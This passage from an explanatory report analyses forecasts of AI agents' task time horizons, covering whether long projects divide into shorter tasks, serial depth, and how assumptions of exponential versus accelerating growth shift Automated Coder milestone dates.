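Forecasts beyond 16 hours depend on what long tasks are like. Cotra argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Nobody could usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game takes a day to write and has separable parts, but they affect one another, so one person working alone is probably fastest. On a month-long software project, people can write a design document, divide the work into tickets, and build the checkout page and the inventory panel at the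 same time.

She suspects that most projects that take many person-months are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it.

Cunningham proposes that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better measure of a task's intrinsic difficulty than the time one person needs. For example, counting how often a horse is mentioned in *Anna Karenina* could take one person ten hours but a team of 300 only a minute or so. The team's time is close to what this reference calls serial depth. Cotra says team time and solo time have been very similar in METR's suite so far, but will soon diverge. If that is right, METR's horizons have tracked serial depth fairly well up to now. The similarity claim is a judgment from people who know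 the tasks, and no published team timings support it.

The argument also requires wide work to be easier for agents than deep work of the same length (a negative γ). As an illustration, suppose that tasks of up to 16 hours are pure chains, and that beyond that, serial depth doubles only when total work quadruples. A 167-hour project then has a depth of 52 hours, and a 2,000-hour project has a depth of 179 hours. Suppose also that the horizon on pure chains is 16 hours and doubles every four months. The table gives the wait until an agent has a 50% chance of completing each project.

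| What determines success | 167-hour project | 2,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| Total work only (γ = 0) | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| Total work and depth equally (γ = −0.5β) | 10 months | 21 months |
| Depth only (γ = −β) | 7 months | 14 months |

If γ is zero, dividing up the work gives a single agent no advantage. If only depth matters, the time horizon measured in solo human time starts to double every two months once it passes 16 hours, which is a faster exponential. Growth keeps accelerating only if projects widen at an increasing rate or depth stops growing altogether.

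In Cotra's extreme case, depth stops growing at about 80 hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon on chains would reach a 50% horizon of 80 hours in 9 months if horizons doubled every four months. But her case requires agents to do such tasks consistently. Since 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, reaching an 80% horizon of 80 hours would take another 9 months (both 9-month figures are derived). Even then, one piece in five would fail, so a large project would still need a way to notice and redo the failed pieces.

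Cotra doubts that the extreme case will fully hold. Projects benefit when everyone involved understands the overall goal in ways that tickets don't capture, and she guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that understanding might take two months. If planning always takes a third of the work, the width can't exceed three. Even if only depth mattered, AI could then do the project at most 1.6 doublings (about 6 months) earlier, and horizons would grow at the same rate (derived). Horizon growth would speed up only if planning took a smaller share of larger projects.

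Her best argument against this limit is that agents are cheap to run and patient. Human teams keep incomplete notes because writing them takes time away from other work, while agents could document everything. The relay experiments with human programmers offer mixed support for this argument, since good notes helped the next player but long ones used up the turn.

The opposing view is that long work differs in kind from short work. Most work that lasts months involves other people, and Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the entire job alone. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no repeated human interaction, so its data don't show which. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their target partly because new employees start to become productive around then. An agent that can do a month of work might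 therefore be able to learn the context of a job, which teams have trouble dividing.

*5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* adds that longer METR tasks tend to require building sophisticated software or refining experiment designs over several rounds, where judgment about quality matters more. It says they may also require narrower expertise that models lack. If longer work is as hard to split as METR requires its tasks to be, agents won't gain much by dividing it.

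Recent demonstrations suggest that agents can complete very large projects, but they don't show that width is the reason. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents finishing very large software jobs with only moderately sophisticated scaffolds. Cotra mentions a browser, a C compiler and the port of a large game, and thinks agents already have horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software. Like the programs in MirrorCode, these jobs come with precise specifications or easy checks, and a check at every step would also help with a deep task. Finding out whether width or checking explains the results would require testing agents on month-long chains with equally good checks.

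The horizons measured in 2026 don't settle the dispute either. In January Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. After seeing the results of Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed more than 100 hours on the kinds of task in METR's suite. The horizon rose from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to a reported 40 hours or so for GPT-6 Astra in September. That is a doubling time of four months (derived), as expected under steady exponential growth. But the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR changed the tasks between the two measurements, so these figures could easily hide a modest acceleration.

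### How much forecast dates depend on accelerating growth

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses METR's horizons to forecast when an AI system will be able to replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project, a milestone it calls an Automated Coder. The model accounts for changes in computing power and for AI speeding up its own development. By default, it also assumes that horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the last. The group argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and their horizon will then be infinite. Kwa and colleagues likewise say that an AI that can do everything expert humans can would have an infinite horizon.

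Cotra expects acceleration because long projects break down into shorter ones, while the AI Futures Project infers it from its expectation that the horizon will eventually become infinite. That expectation, even if correct, wouldn't establish when growth will start to accelerate or how quickly. In a published exchange with the group, a critic objected that even a superintelligent system would be finite, so its horizon might go from 10 years to 100 to 1,000 without ever becoming infinite. The group agreed that exponential growth is generally more common but still preferred a superexponential curve for METR's trend.

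The choice changes the dates substantially. The AI Futures Project gives results for Kokotajlo's preferred settings and for an older model published with its AI 2027 scenario, which forecast a similar but more demanding milestone, a superhuman coder.

| Model and assumption | Date of the milestone |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's settings, accelerating growth | about 2029 (derived) |
| Kokotajlo's settings, exponential growth | 2034 |
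| Kokotajlo's settings, exponential growth with four-month doublings | 2030 |
| AI 2027 model, accelerating growth | January 2027 |
| AI 2027 model, exponential growth | September 2028 |

With Kokotajlo's settings, accelerating growth brings the milestone forward by five years, but most of that difference disappears if the exponential trend has a four-month doubling time. The recent doubling time therefore matters almost as much as the shape of the curve, and it is the number most sensitive to errors in the time labels of long tasks. According to Kwa, changing only the parameter that controls the acceleration can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

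The illustrative calculation in the table shows why such a small difference in shape has such a large effect. It starts at 16 hours with a first doubling of four months, then shortens each later doubling by a fixed percentage. In the discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of the paper's authors explained that the team left out an accelerating forecast because it would depend heavily on prior beliefs, such as whether each doubling speeds up by 10% or 20%.

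| Each doubling takes | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | Unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same time as the last | 13.5 months | 28 months | never |
| 10% less time than the last | 12 months | 21 months | 40 months |
| 20% less time than the last | 10.6 months | 16 months | 20 months |

The three assumptions give forecast dates less than three months apart for a month-long horizon, far too close to distinguish with current measurements. For an unlimited horizon, the dates differ by 20 months or more. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes the same problem in existing data, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that the 14 tasks covering the range of progress in 2025 are too few to support large claims about timelines.

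Forecasters also disagree about how long the horizon needs to be. Kokotajlo asks whether an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. These differ by about ten doublings, which take 41 months at a four-month doubling time and 72 months at seven (derived). A horizon of a few weeks could be enough if long projects are collections of shorter tasks, but the required horizon may be much longer if they depend on accumulated context. The assumption about task shape therefore affects both how fast horizons grow and how long they need to be, and Kokotajlo notes that he may not be able to change the growth curve while leaving the required horizon fixed.

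Kokotajlo thinks the faster progress since 2024 more likely came from companies greatly expanding reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards models for completing tasks, than from growth already accelerating in this way. Other benchmarks, which have no reason to accelerate without limit, sped up at the same time. He thinks companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace, but he still considers it plausible that the acceleration has begun. He also worries that METR will stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are more expensive to build and time. It would then be hard to tell whether the trend was continuing steadily or accelerating, just as forecasts were becoming most sensitive to the difference.
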